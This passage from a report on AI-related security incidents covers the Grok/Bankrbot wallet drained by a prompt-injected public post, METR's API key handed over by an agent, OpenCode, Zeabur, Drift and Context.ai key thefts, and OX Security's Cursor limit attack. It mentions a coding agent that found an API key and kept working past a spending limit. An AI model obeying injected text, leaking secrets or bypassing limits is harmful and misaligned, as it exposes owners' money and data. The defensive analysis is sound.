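Isaac and Tan's documents show a narrower response inside Meta, where staff agreed to "leave all products on" and to pause one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords. This may be the tool that Meta told the states it had disabled, but neither account links the two.

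By early October 2026, news organisations had not widely reported any fine, regulator's decision or court case over the incident. ClassActionU, a website that recruits claimants, was inviting affected users to join a possible class action.

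## A public post that moved cryptocurrency: Grok and Bankrbot

On 4 May 2026 a cryptocurrency wallet tied to Grok's account on X sent about three billion DRB tokens to a stranger. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies in public to X users who tag it. Bankrbot, a trading bot from the company Bankr, carries out orders that people write in ordinary posts. According to Bankr, an attacker got Grok to post such an order. Meta's recovery tool had failed to compare two email addresses. A similar check would not have caught this order, because it did come from the account that the wallet belonged to.

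### How a chatbot came to have a wallet

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. A wallet is an address on that ledger and a private key, the secret used to sign transfers out of the address. Bankr's users don't have to handle keys. The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025) explains that when someone first deals with Bankrbot on X, software from a company called Privy creates a wallet and connects it to that person's X login. The person can then tag Bankrbot in a post and ask it to buy, sell or send cryptocurrency.

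Grok got its wallet in this way in March 2025, apparently without anyone at xAI asking for one. On 7 March a user asked Grok to suggest a name for a new token. Grok replied with "DebtReliefBot", or DRB, and Bankrbot treated the reply as a request to issue the token. At the time an account needed five million of Bankr's tokens to launch a new one, and Grok's wallet held too few. Someone from Bankr's community sent it the missing tokens, and the launch went ahead.

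The creator of a token launched through Bankr earns a small fee on each trade. Users got Grok to launch 16 more tokens, and by 13 March the wallet had collected over half a million dollars, partly in DRB. The blogger mleejr wrote in *Grok's Million Dollar Moment is Loading* that the wallet held about 1.2 per cent of all DRB a few weeks after DRB's launch. An attacker didn't need the login to Grok's X account, because Grok replies to anybody who tags it. The blogger described that login as the money's only protection and asked whether xAI would keep the account secure.

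### The loss of March 2025

The first misuse came on 7 March, the day of the launch. Peaster (2025), in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*, reports that a user prompted Grok into handing over about 4 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency) in trading fees. In response, Bankr made its bot ignore Grok. Bankr's founder, known as Deployer, told The Block that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet".

Neither The Block's report nor ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*, which is based on it, mentions the lost 4 ETH. The OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) classed the episode as a hazard because it judged that nobody had yet been harmed. If Peaster is right, somebody had already taken money by the same route, though 4 ETH was a small amount compared with the $600,000 or more in fees that the wallet later collected.

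Bankr's block on Grok was no longer in place when the attack happened in May 2026. Deployer said that an earlier version of the agent had a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies, so that one language model could not pass injected instructions to another, but that Bankr's developers left the rule out when they rewrote the agent. He is the only source for the omission, but he was admitting his own company's mistake, and reports from 2025 confirm that the block had existed. He is not reported to have said when the rewrite took place, so it is unclear how long the wallet was exposed.

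Software teams commonly guard against this kind of mistake with a regression test, which checks that an old flaw has not returned. Bankr could have written one that posted a transfer order from a test account standing in for Grok and failed if any money moved.

### What the public ledger shows

The fullest account of the transfer is CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*. The evidence for its steps is uneven:

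| Reported step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Grok's wallet holds a Bankr Club membership token, which widens what it can do | Press reports, which disagree about how the token got there |
| The attacker publishes an encoded post addressed to Grok | Later accounts only, since the post is gone |
| Grok decodes it and replies with an order that tags Bankrbot | Bankr's statement that Grok issued the instruction, and press accounts of the wording |
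| The wallet sends three billion DRB to the attacker's address | The public ledger, and a post by Bankrbot |
| The recipient moves the tokens to a second wallet and sells them | Commentators who followed the ledger |

The transfer is beyond reasonable doubt. John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* gives its identifier and its place in the ledger of Base, the blockchain on which DRB trades, so anyone can look it up. The ledger shows the sender, recipient, amount and time, but not why the wallet made the transfer or who wrote the post that led to it.

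It is less clear how the membership token got into the wallet. John, citing the X commentator Jeremybtc, describes it as a gift from the attacker that unlocked the wallet's transfer functions, and so does BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. CryptoSlate writes only that the attacker found the token in the wallet beforehand. A gift is plausible, because donated tokens had already unlocked Grok's wallet once, for the DRB launch. Bankr tied permissions to what a wallet held, and anyone can send a token to any wallet, so a stranger could widen Grok's permissions without asking its owner. Membership can't always have been necessary for moving money, because the 4 ETH left the wallet a week before Peaster described Bankr Club as still in preparation.

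The attacker's use of Morse code, which features in many headlines, is also uncertain. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the attacker "allegedly" asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and relay it to Bankrbot. CryptoSlate could not review the deleted post and thinks it may have included other formatting tricks. John and BeInCrypto mention Morse code only as a technique known from similar attacks. Morse code might have helped hide the order from a filter, but nobody has shown that Grok had such a filter, and a plain request to repeat a sentence might have worked as well.

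Bankr confirmed the attack publicly. The reports quote no statement from xAI, only a post by Grok that described a prompt injection attack and recommended tighter safeguards. John treats this post as confirmation, but a chatbot's post about its own case probably draws on what other people have written, so it adds little to Bankr's account. It also doesn't commit xAI to anything.

### A reply that counted as an order

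Grok could not move money. If the usual account is right, it translated a message for the attacker, as chatbots routinely do for strangers. The attacker was entitled to ask for a translation but not to spend the wallet's money. His words could trigger a transfer only once Bankrbot read them under Grok's name.

Under Bankr's rules, whoever controls an X account controls its wallet. This is reasonable for a person, who normally decides what to post, but any user can influence what Grok posts. Bankrbot identified the account correctly but wrongly treated the post as the owner's request for the transfer, which made it a confused deputy.

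A post-mortem by the blockchain security company SlowMist, summarised in AI Pulse Daily Brief (2026), found that the trading agent had executed the transfer without checking where the instruction came from. But a check of the sending account alone would have passed, since the instruction came from Grok's own account. Bankrbot would have had to identify the person whose post Grok was answering and give the order only that person's rights. The attacker could then have spent only his own money. This applies the rule that Willison and Bista proposed for a single model to a chain of two.

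The step back may not be enough. Grok can also read web pages and other people's posts, so the text that shaped a reply may not come from the person who asked for it. Ignoring Grok completely is cruder but more dependable, and Bankr has now gone back to doing so, with what it calls a stronger block. However, this block doesn't cover other X accounts that have Bankr wallets and post text written by a language model.

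Vadim, an AI agent specialist quoted in Cryptoast's *Plus de 200 000 dollars volés à une IA*, argued that developers should stop building systems that accept a model's text as authorisation to move money, and that making models smarter is the wrong remedy. He blamed Bankr, which in his view had operational control of the wallet. Bankr replied to such criticism that it holds no keys and that the X account has control. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Bankr's software was able to get a transfer signed in response to a public post, whoever formally held the key.

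### The value and the returned money

Estimates of the loss run from about $150,000 to $210,000. They differ mainly because they use different prices for the same three billion tokens. Each token was worth a few thousandths of a cent, so a difference of two thousandths of a cent accounts for the whole range. The price also fell sharply when the recipient sold. BeInCrypto and John both put the value at the moment of the transfer at $174,000, and AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit* gives a range of $155,000 to $180,000. The attacker may well have received less, because a large sale pushes down the price of a thinly traded token.

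Deployer said that 80 per cent of the funds had come back and that he would discuss the remaining 20 per cent with the DRB community. If the funds were worth $174,000 in total, about $35,000 was still outstanding. John writes only that most of the money came back. According to the AI Incident Database, linked funds were "later returned or converted".

CryptoSlate mentions reports that the attacker kept the rest as an informal bug bounty. According to BeInCrypto, the DRB Task Force, a group that speaks for the token's community, rejected that description and called the case theft. The group said the attacker offered to return 80 per cent only after the community had obtained his personal details. Moving a single token would have been enough to prove the flaw.

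It isn't clear who owned the money. xAI had not set up the wallet and is not known to have claimed the fees, and Deployer proposed to settle the last fifth with DRB's community rather than xAI. Ordinary holders of DRB also lost money when the price fell, and refunding Grok's wallet doesn't compensate them.

### Confirmation, limits and approved recipients

Requiring the owner's confirmation would have stopped the transfer, provided that Grok couldn't answer the request. If Bankrbot had asked "Are you sure?" in a public reply, the attacker could have tried to get Grok to say yes. A message to a person's phone or mailbox would have avoided this. Bankr says that no one at xAI administered the wallet, so nobody would have received the message, but the tokens would have stayed where they were without a reply. According to a copy of Bankr's guide to transfers, large ones "may require additional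 confirmation", but none of the accounts of 4 May describes any.

A spending limit would have reduced the loss without preventing it. With a limit of $1,000 a day, the attacker would have got less than one per cent of the $174,000 on the first day, and Bankr could have paused the wallet before the second. The limit has to apply to the total over a period as well as to each transfer, or an attacker can split one large payment into many small ones.

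A list of approved recipients would have blocked the transfer, because the attacker's address would not have been on it. Such a list suits a wallet that pays the same few parties, but is a nuisance for one whose owner sends tokens to new people every day. The protection also depends on who can change the list. Circle, another company that provides wallets for agents, emails the owner a code to confirm each rule, so text that an agent has read can't loosen the rules by itself. At Bankr, if the reports are right, a stranger loosened the rules by giving the wallet a membership token.

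Bankr did offer some such controls. Its support page describes lists of approved recipients for API keys, and advises people who run agents to keep them in a separate account with its own wallet. After the attack, Deployer pointed users to restrictions on API keys, including which internet addresses may use them, and to a switch that stops Bankrbot from acting on replies on X. Only the switch clearly addresses the 4 May attack, because the order arrived as a post and not through an API key. But the switch does little to protect a wallet that Bankr created automatically for an account owner who never asked for one, because the owner has to find the setting and change it. Bankr would protect such wallets better by keeping transfers by public post off until the owner turns them on.

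### Payments outside cryptocurrency

Public reports of an attacker getting an agent to pay out ordinary money are scarce. John cites as precedent a bot built by an OpenAI developer that sent a stranger its entire holding of a novelty token, worth $250,000. The token was also cryptocurrency, and a coding error caused the transfer. CryptoSlate warns that an attacker could mislead trading agents that hold exchange keys by planting instructions in market commentary, but it doesn't name a case of this happening.

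Some cases may never become public. A shop can often cancel a false refund, and a bank can dispute a card payment or hold a suspicious transfer, so the parties may settle privately. Such payments also usually pass through fraud checks that don't depend on language models.

Once a wallet has signed a transfer and the network has recorded it, there is normally no bank that can reverse it, so recovery depends on the recipient, public pressure or the police. Grok's wallet was unusually exposed because anyone could see its balance and write to the chatbot whose posts controlled it. That openness later let people follow the tokens from one wallet to the next, but most of the money came back only because the recipient agreed to return it.

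## A stolen key and a $600,000 bill at METR

In March 2026 a thief copied an API key belonging to the research organisation METR and used it to run language models for three weeks. The credits used had a commercial value of about $600,000, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* points out, but METR lost no money because the company that makes the models had given it the credits for free. The thief couldn't return the computing once it was used, whereas most of the tokens taken from Grok's wallet could be sent back. METR (2026) disclosed the theft on 31 August without naming the company.

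### A dashboard without a login

A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and managed them through a web app. The researcher had "vibe-coded" the app, describing what it should do and letting an AI model write the code. The researcher had put the app on the public internet to be able to reach it from anywhere, and visitors were supposed to log in with a Google account. The server also held a METR key for running models.

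A fault made the app fail open, so when its login check stopped working, it let everyone in. It should have blocked access instead. The app gave no warning that the check was off, and for several days anyone who found the address could use the dashboard.

METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching lists of newly registered websites. When a site obtains the certificate it needs for encrypted connections, the issuer normally records the site's name in a public log. An attacker can search these logs for new names containing words related to language models or agents, since such a site may be a hastily built app that uses a key.

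The attacker then asked one of the agents for its key, and the agent gave it to him. He also added his own SSH key to the server, so he could have logged back in remotely even after the researcher repaired the login page.

He was arguably using prompt injection, since he had no authority to instruct the agent. He typed directly into the box meant for the researcher, so he didn't need to hide text in an email or imitate a developer's note. The app identified users only by their login.

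Asking the agent was only the quickest way for the attacker to get the key once he was inside. If the model had refused, he could have rephrased the request. Most of the models that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested revealed a secret they had been instructed to protect. He could also have searched the server himself, because anyone who can add an SSH key to a machine can read most of its files. A working login would have kept him away from both the agent and the server.

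Storing the key in a vault would have helped more than a refusal, because the attacker could then have run models only through the dashboard, and only until someone closed it. Instead, he had his own copy of the key. METR says the app was exposed for several days and the misuse lasted three weeks, so the key probably still worked for him after the app was no longer public.

METR's existing rules limited the theft in one respect. METR sorts its data and credentials into four classes of sensitivity, and this researcher had access only to the lower two. The stolen key worked for models that anybody can buy access to. Keys for unreleased models, or for models without their usual safeguards, belong to a higher class. With one of those, the thief could have made requests that the public versions refuse.

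### Why nobody noticed

METR gives three reasons why the theft went unnoticed for so long:

- Its staff routinely run experiments that use very large amounts of text, and tests of unreleased models produce many odd error messages. Some of these report that METR has reached a rate limit, the most requests a provider accepts in a given time. Staff had learned that such messages often don't mean heavy use.
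- The internal usage dashboard did not show data on rate-limited requests to all users, even when they were occurring.
- METR wasn't paying for the credits, so no invoice or empty account would have stopped the thief. At the time there was also no way to set a spending limit on a key of this kind.

A small firm that normally spends $200 a month would notice a $28,000 charge on the first day if it checked its usage. At METR, testing a new model might legitimately cause a jump of that size. To tell theft from legitimate use, someone would have had to compare each key's usage with the experiments then running. METR found the source only after staff recognised that no evaluation accounted for the increase.

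Staff then shut down the server, replaced every credential on it, withdrew the researcher's access, and copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. They also told the company that had supplied the credits. Calif, a security firm that METR employs, made its own assessment, and the investigation found nothing compromised beyond the one key.

Most of METR's lasting changes concern either the server or the delay in noticing the problem. METR clarified its rules about putting its keys on machines it doesn't own, and it now requires a security review before a researcher puts an app on the public internet. A review could catch a fail-open login if the reviewer switches off the login service and then tries to get in. METR also extended its monitoring, removed alerts that staff had learned to ignore, and added spend alerts to keys "where possible". Its later measures include shorter-lived credentials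 and monitoring for unusual use of keys.

The spend alerts address the delay most directly, but the wording suggests that some keys still lack them. Credentials that expire sooner would limit losses even if nobody was monitoring spending. If the key had expired after a week, the thief would have had at most seven days to use it, enough to spend about $200,000 at his average rate, unless he could have taken its replacement from the same server.

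In May 2026 METR faced a longer attack, after a tip that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to the newest models. They used agents to search METR's public systems for flaws, tried passwords and sent staff deceptive emails. METR doesn't link these attackers to the March theft and found no sign that they obtained anything private. It did find a flaw in one of its public tools, reported by an independent researcher, that could have exposed unpublished data.

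### How a stolen key becomes money

Security researchers use the term LLMjacking for the use of stolen credentials to run language models at the owner's expense. The cloud security company Sysdig described it in 2024. Its report *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes motives ranging from free personal use to selling access to people whom a provider has banned or who live in countries under sanctions. By then, some thieves were using companies' stolen cloud credentials to switch on models that the companies had not been using.

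Resale is probably the easiest way to make money from a stolen key. A reseller sets up a proxy, a server that takes customers' requests and passes them to the provider with a stolen key attached. Customers pay less than the official price, and the reseller pays nothing for the models, so almost all the income is profit. When a provider cancels one key, the reseller can switch to another. Smith's *AI Token Jacking* reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has seen stolen keys enter such services within minutes.

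Some thieves use the access for other attacks. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* reports that malware writers and phishers want to use AI in their work. A stolen key suits them because the provider's records point to the victim.

A fourth possible use is distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of an expensive one. This takes an enormous number of answers, which a developer with a stolen key can get without paying or giving their name.

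Thieves can also take over an ordinary subscription. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026) reports that malware copied logged-in Claude sessions from people's computers, so the thieves needed no password. Losses can exceed the subscription price if the account buys more credit automatically. Okta reports that some providers now log out affected users and remove their stored payment cards.

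### What a day of theft costs

Sysdig estimated in May 2024 that an undiscovered theft could cost its victim more than $46,000 a day, and in September it raised the figure to over $100,000. Both estimates assume that nobody stops the thief, and Sysdig has a commercial interest in them because it sells monitoring to stop such thefts. But it also had a real case, reported by MSSP Alert, in which a victim owed $30,000 after three hours. At that rate a full day would have cost $240,000, more than twice the higher estimate.

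METR's $600,000 bill over 21 days works out to about $28,600 a day. For a rough comparison, Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that a later theft cost a team of three developers in Mexico about $82,000 over two days in February, or about $41,000 a day. The team normally spent about $180 a month.

| Case | Value of the stolen use | Duration | Average per day |
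|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig's victim (2024) | $30,000 | 3 hours | $240,000 if it had continued |
| Team in Mexico | $82,000 | 2 days | $41,000 |
| METR (March 2026) | $600,000 | 21 days | $28,600 |

Three cases are too few to establish a typical loss, and they became public because the sums were startling. Daily averages also hide the busiest days. Still, the small team lost more per day than METR did, so small customers can't assume that a theft will be small.

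The loss is the thief's daily spending multiplied by the days until somebody stops him. An owner can reduce the first number with a cap, which makes the provider refuse requests beyond a set amount, and the second with an alert. For METR's theft, the results would have been roughly as follows:

| | Stopped after 21 days | Stopped after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $600,000 | $28,600 |
| Cap of $10,000 a day | $210,000 | $10,000 |
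| Cap of $1,000 a day | $21,000 | $1,000 |

These figures assume that the owner isn't using the key. If METR's own experiments had cost $8,000 a day under a cap of $10,000, the thief could have spent only the remaining $2,000 a day, or $42,000 over three weeks. But a heavy user has to set the cap high enough for its busiest day, which leaves a thief plenty to spend on quiet days. A separate key for each project, with its own low cap, would leave much less.

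Google's budget alerts don't limit usage or charges, according to VPNCentral's *Stolen Gemini API Key Turned $180 Bill to $82000 in Two Days*. People often mistake such alerts for spending caps. To stop spending, a customer has to connect the alert to a program that switches off billing, which also shuts down the project's other paid services.

Even a configured spending limit may not hold. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes a July bill of $812.47 against a limit of $600. The user's coding agent had used up its subscription, found an API key in a file and written a program that used the key to keep working. No attacker was involved. This is one person's account, but it is a reason to test a limit before relying on it.

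### Platforms that keep their customers' keys

METR lost a key from its own researcher's server, whereas customers of OpenCode Console and Zeabur lost keys they had stored with another company. A website can store passwords in a scrambled form that it never has to reverse, but a platform that calls OpenAI for its customers has to send the real key. A thief who gets far enough into the platform can therefore collect many working keys at once.

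#### OpenCode Console

OpenCode is the coding agent that Zoppi Serpa and colleagues used as their attacker. Its paid web service, Console, lets a team share access to models without giving each member the underlying keys. On 17 October 2026 the company announced that attackers had broken in the night before. In its email to customers, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026), it said that the attackers had reached an old system it was about to shut down, and that saved keys "may have been exposed".

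The company put the share affected at 1.4 per cent of Console users, and all of those affected had linked outside providers. Working out how many people lost a key would require the total number of Console users. The 13 million monthly users that the company's chief executive claimed in July are users of OpenCode as a whole. People who run OpenCode only on their own computers were not affected, since their keys never reach the company.

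Several customers learned of the theft from their providers before they heard from OpenCode. Financiarul's *Breșa OpenCode a adus unor utilizatori taxări de peste 1.000 de dolari* (2026) reproduces a post by one customer who received alerts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at bedtime. Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026) reports charges of $281 from OpenAI and $168 from Anthropic for one user, more than $700 for another and $1,700 for a third. Users supplied these figures, and OpenCode has not published a total.

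Anthropic and Google blocked keys they considered exposed. OpenAI said it had worked with OpenCode to return the credits the thieves used, and OpenCode said it was still reimbursing people, according to UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users*. The reports don't mention refunds from Anthropic or Google.

OpenCode linked the breach to a "large scale distillation attack" but didn't explain how they were connected. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, objected that this stretches the word "distillation" to cover an ordinary theft of keys, and he could not see how the volume related to training a model. His doubt seems justified for now, because the charges would look the same if the thieves had resold the access.

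#### Zeabur

Zeabur, based in Taiwan, hosts applications for its customers. Their settings, including API keys, are stored as environment variables. Lin (2026), in *Zeabur August 2026 security incident*, gives the company's account of the break-in on 27 August, and it is much more detailed than anything OpenCode has published. The attacker moved through Zeabur's systems in these steps:

1. One customer was running NextChat, a chat application for language models, with a flaw in its MCP functions. They didn't properly check who was allowed to use them, and the attacker used this to run his own code.
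2. The application ran on a cluster, a group of machines that many customers shared. From there he could reach a cache that held old Zeabur API keys. He tested them in bulk and found one belonging to an administrator.
3. With that key he read the settings of an internal service, which contained a key with full control over Zeabur's Amazon account.
4. The Amazon account gave him control of the shared cluster. A maintenance job there had a private connection to Zeabur's main database and a password that could read more than the job needed.
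5. He read the customers' environment variables from the database.

The attackers did not have to manipulate a model. As at METR, the first failure was that nothing checked who was giving the commands. The later failures resemble Cline's, because a minor job could again be used to reach something valuable. Zeabur was already retiring both the shared clusters and the old keys, and OpenCode was shutting down the system that its attackers entered. Systems that are being retired tend to get less attention, even though the credentials in them still work.

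The bulk reading began at 11:52 UTC on 27 August. Zeabur's monitoring missed it, and the company learned of the theft at 02:34 the next morning, when someone reported that a key was being abused. It first notified customers about six hours later, but it had misjudged how much the attacker had read and sent a second notice that afternoon. Customers who relied on the first notice may have left some exposed keys in use for another eight hours.

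Zeabur does not say what share of its customers lost keys or how much the thieves spent. It promised to compensate customers who could document the misuse with records from their provider. By 30 August it had verified about 63 per cent of the claims and was reviewing another 21 per cent, according to Zeabur's *Unauthorized Access to Project Environment Variable Data* (2026). The company planned to arrange payment of verified claims by 30 September, but had not confirmed any payments as of its last update on 9 September.

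| | METR | OpenCode Console | Zeabur |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | Staff, up to three weeks later | Customers' spend alerts, the same night | A report of key abuse, within a day |
| Affected | One key | 1.4 per cent of Console users | Not published |
| Charges | About $600,000 in free credits | Up to $1,700 per reported user | Not published |
| Who bears the cost | The model developer | OpenAI returned credits, and OpenCode promised refunds | Zeabur promised compensation |

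Customers of such platforms depend on the platform to notice a theft, unless they have their own alerts. Respan's *Gateway is temporarily down* (2026) describes a similar theft in June at another company that held customers' provider keys. Respan flagged suspicious use at 11 p.m. and asked customers to replace their keys at 2 p.m. the next day. At METR's average hourly rate, those 15 hours would have cost one customer about $18,000.

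Refunds also depend on goodwill as much as on entitlement. The team in Mexico said Google had not offered to reduce its bill. People who expose their own keys can only ask the provider for relief, while those whose keys leak through a platform can also ask the platform to pay.

### Running up a bill without stealing a key

An attacker can also run up charges through the victim's own application. Replacing a stolen key stops the thief, but it doesn't help here, because the requests come from the legitimate application, which would use the new key too.

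The security company OX Security demonstrated this with Cursor, a programming tool that companies pay for by usage. One of OX's developers had accidentally spent the firm's monthly Cursor budget within hours. He then found that he could raise the team's spending limit to more than $1 million without being an administrator, and that the administrator received no notice.

ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company’s entire Cursor budget in one sitting* describes how OX Security turned this into an attack with two links. When a team member clicks the first link, it places instructions in Cursor's chat that open the billing settings and raise the limit. The second starts an endless loop of requests. ITPro doesn't report that anyone has used the method against a real company.

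The attack got past the spending limit because the agent could change it. Grok's wallet may have had the same weakness. Only an administrator should be able to raise a limit, and the setting should be kept where the agent can't reach it.

A customer could attack the bicycle shop's assistant in this way even if there were nothing to steal. Suppose the model reads 1,000 tokens in its first round and every tool call adds another 1,000. The model rereads the whole stream each round, so it reads 3,000 tokens for an ordinary ticket with two rounds. For a ticket that keeps it searching for 100 rounds, it reads just over 5 million, about 1,700 times as many tokens for 50 times as many rounds. Providers often charge less for text that the model has recently read, which reduces the difference in cost but doesn't eliminate it.

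The shop can end each ticket after, say, ten rounds, which limits the reading to 55,000 tokens per ticket. It also needs a limit for each customer, since an attacker could open hundreds of tickets. A single daily cap for the whole assistant would protect the shop's money, but an attacker could use it up early in the day and leave other customers without answers.

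## Stolen access tokens at Drift and Context.ai

The key stolen from METR could only be used to run models. In August 2025 an attacker stole the access tokens held by Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers, and used them to copy records from many of those companies. In spring 2026 someone got into the systems of Vercel, which hosts websites for software developers, by using a token that Context.ai, the maker of an AI office assistant, had stored for a user. In both breaches the attackers took credentials that the products had collected in order to work, and nobody is known to have manipulated a model.

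### Why a supplier holds so many tokens

The Record explains that companies typically connect Drift, a sales chatbot, to other systems, above all Salesforce. This saves employees from copying every conversation into the company's records. An employee sets up the connection once by logging in to Salesforce, with a phone code if the company requires one, and approving an OAuth token for Drift.

From then on, Drift needs only the token to connect to Salesforce. Drift has to work when the employee is away, so Salesforce can't ask them for a new code each time. OAuth commonly uses an access token, which opens the system but expires fairly soon, and a refresh token, which lasts much longer and can be exchanged for new access tokens. An attacker who gets into the supplier's systems can copy both and keep renewing their access until somebody cancels the tokens.

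Two-factor authentication protects the login, as it probably did for some Instagram users, but a thief with a stolen access token doesn't need to log in. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) adds that OAuth tokens keep working after the user changes their password, often have broad permissions, and are rarely reviewed after approval.

The supplier also has to keep a separate token for each customer and each connected service, so a supplier with 1,000 customers that each connect five services holds 5,000 tokens. Salesloft, which bought Drift in 2024, claimed more than 5,000 customers, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Whoever broke into Drift did not have to deceive any of Drift's customers, whereas other attackers who went after Salesforce data earlier that summer had to phone employees at every target and persuade them to connect a malicious app. Victims of that earlier campaign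 included Adidas and Qantas.

### Ten days in customers' Salesforce systems

Mandiant, Google's incident response company, investigated the attack for Salesloft, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes its findings. Between March and June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows. The Hacker News (2025) reports that investigators found only limited reconnaissance in the Salesloft and Drift applications. The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens.

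CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account or reached Drift's AWS environment. A cloud key in the downloaded code or in a workflow's secrets would explain the move from GitHub to AWS, but that is a guess.

What he did with the tokens is much better documented, because Google's threat intelligence staff published his queries. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that he was active from 8 August until at least 18 August. He first counted a company's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported them in bulk, with one query requesting up to 10,000 support cases. Salesforce returned the data because the requests came with a valid token for an approved application. Google found no flaw in Salesforce itself.

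The attacker deleted his query jobs afterwards, but the logs were unaffected, so companies could still check what he had taken. Google also published 20 internet addresses that he had used. Eighteen were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, and Drift's own servers were very unlikely to have connected to Salesforce through Tor. A rule that accepted Drift's token only from Drift's addresses would have blocked those requests. It might not have stopped him for long, since he had also been inside Drift's cloud environment and could perhaps have sent the queries from there.

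On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect the two products without telling them that anyone had stolen tokens, as Krebs on Security points out. Customers learned of the theft from Google six days later. Salesloft had also indicated that companies without a Salesforce connection were safe, which turned out to be wrong. On 28 August Google said the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. The attacker could reach only the accounts that users had connected to Drift. Google cancelled these tokens and advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to the product as potentially compromised.

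That advice covered many services. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers stole tokens for hundreds of services, including Slack, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Google confirmed misuse only for Salesforce and Google Workspace.

Larsen and colleagues don't say how many organisations lost data, only that "numerous" Salesforce systems were affected. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed by early September 2025 that the breach affected them. The real number is probably higher, because a company can find the theft in its logs without disclosing it. Salesloft's 5,000 customers can't be used to estimate the number, since many of them may never have used Drift.

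It is also unclear who stole the tokens. Participants in a Telegram channel claimed responsibility under a name that combined those of three known hacking groups. Larsen told Krebs on Security that they seemed to know only what had been publicly reported, and that no compelling evidence linked the theft to any known group.

### Passwords inside sales records

Google concluded that the attacker mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the records, the attacker searched them for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store large amounts of data.

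The sales database probably contains credentials because it stores support cases. A customer who can't get a product to work writes to the supplier and pastes in a configuration file, or a password so that support staff can log in. After the problem is solved, the password stays in the closed case for years. Kenney and colleagues would call this propagation, and it does not require a language model.

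Cancelling Drift's tokens therefore stopped the attacker from querying Salesforce, but any password he had found in the copied records still worked. That password might also belong to someone else, such as a client of the company that used Drift. Google warned that the right credentials could let the attacker move on to victims' clients and partners, and advised companies to search their own Salesforce records for secrets and replace every one they found. This is laborious, and companies may never have thought of the data they have to search as sensitive.

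Drift's tokens also seem to have allowed more access than a sales chatbot needs. Such a chatbot has to create leads and look up accounts, but it is hard to see why it would need to read 10,000 old support cases, unless the customer also used it for support. With a narrower token, the attacker would still have got names and phone numbers, but fewer passwords.

### From an office assistant to Vercel

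In June 2025, Context.ai released its AI Office Suite, in which AI agents helped people build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. An optional feature let the agents act in the user's other applications. To support this, Context.ai stored an OAuth token for each connected account. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) describes the suite as a consumer product, separate from what it sells to companies.

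Vercel was not a customer. At least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted the product "Allow All" permissions, and Vercel's settings for Google Workspace let him do so. The attack went through these steps:

1. In March 2026 or earlier, an intruder got into the Amazon environment where Context.ai ran the office suite, and probably copied the tokens of some users.
2. With one of these tokens he took over the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account.
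3. From there he got into the employee's account at Vercel.
4. He moved on into Vercel's internal systems, and listed and decrypted environment variables belonging to Vercel's customers.

The companies' bulletins support this sequence but don't explain how the attacker got from a Google account to a Vercel account. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, wrote only of "a series of maneuvers". A reset link or saved password in the employee's mailbox would have been enough, as would a single login for both systems.

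How the attack began is less certain. Trend Micro, relying on the security company Hudson Rock and on CyberScoop, reports that a Context.ai employee's computer was infected with Lumma Stealer in about February 2026, reportedly after the employee downloaded cheat scripts for the game Roblox. Lumma is an infostealer, malware that copies saved passwords and logged-in sessions. RH-ISAC's *Vercel Discloses Unauthorized Access to Internal Systems; ShinyHunters Claims Responsibility* adds that the malware collected Google Workspace credentials and logins for several infrastructure services. Trend Micro marks the infection as confirmed and cites Context.ai's bulletin among its sources, but that bulletin doesn't mention malware. The infection is plausible, but so far only outsiders have reported it.

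Context.ai noticed the intruder in March. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, warned one customer, closed the Amazon environment and shut down the office suite entirely. It did not learn until April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens. As at Cline, the stolen tokens still worked after the company closed the entry point, in this case because Google had issued them and still accepted them. Context.ai could have asked Google to cancel every token it held as a precaution, but it would have had to suspect the theft in March.

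### What the "sensitive" flag did

Vercel's customers, like Zeabur's, keep both harmless settings and secrets in environment variables. If a customer marked a variable as "sensitive", Vercel stored it so that the customer's website could still use the value but nobody could read it back, not even the customer on Vercel's dashboard.

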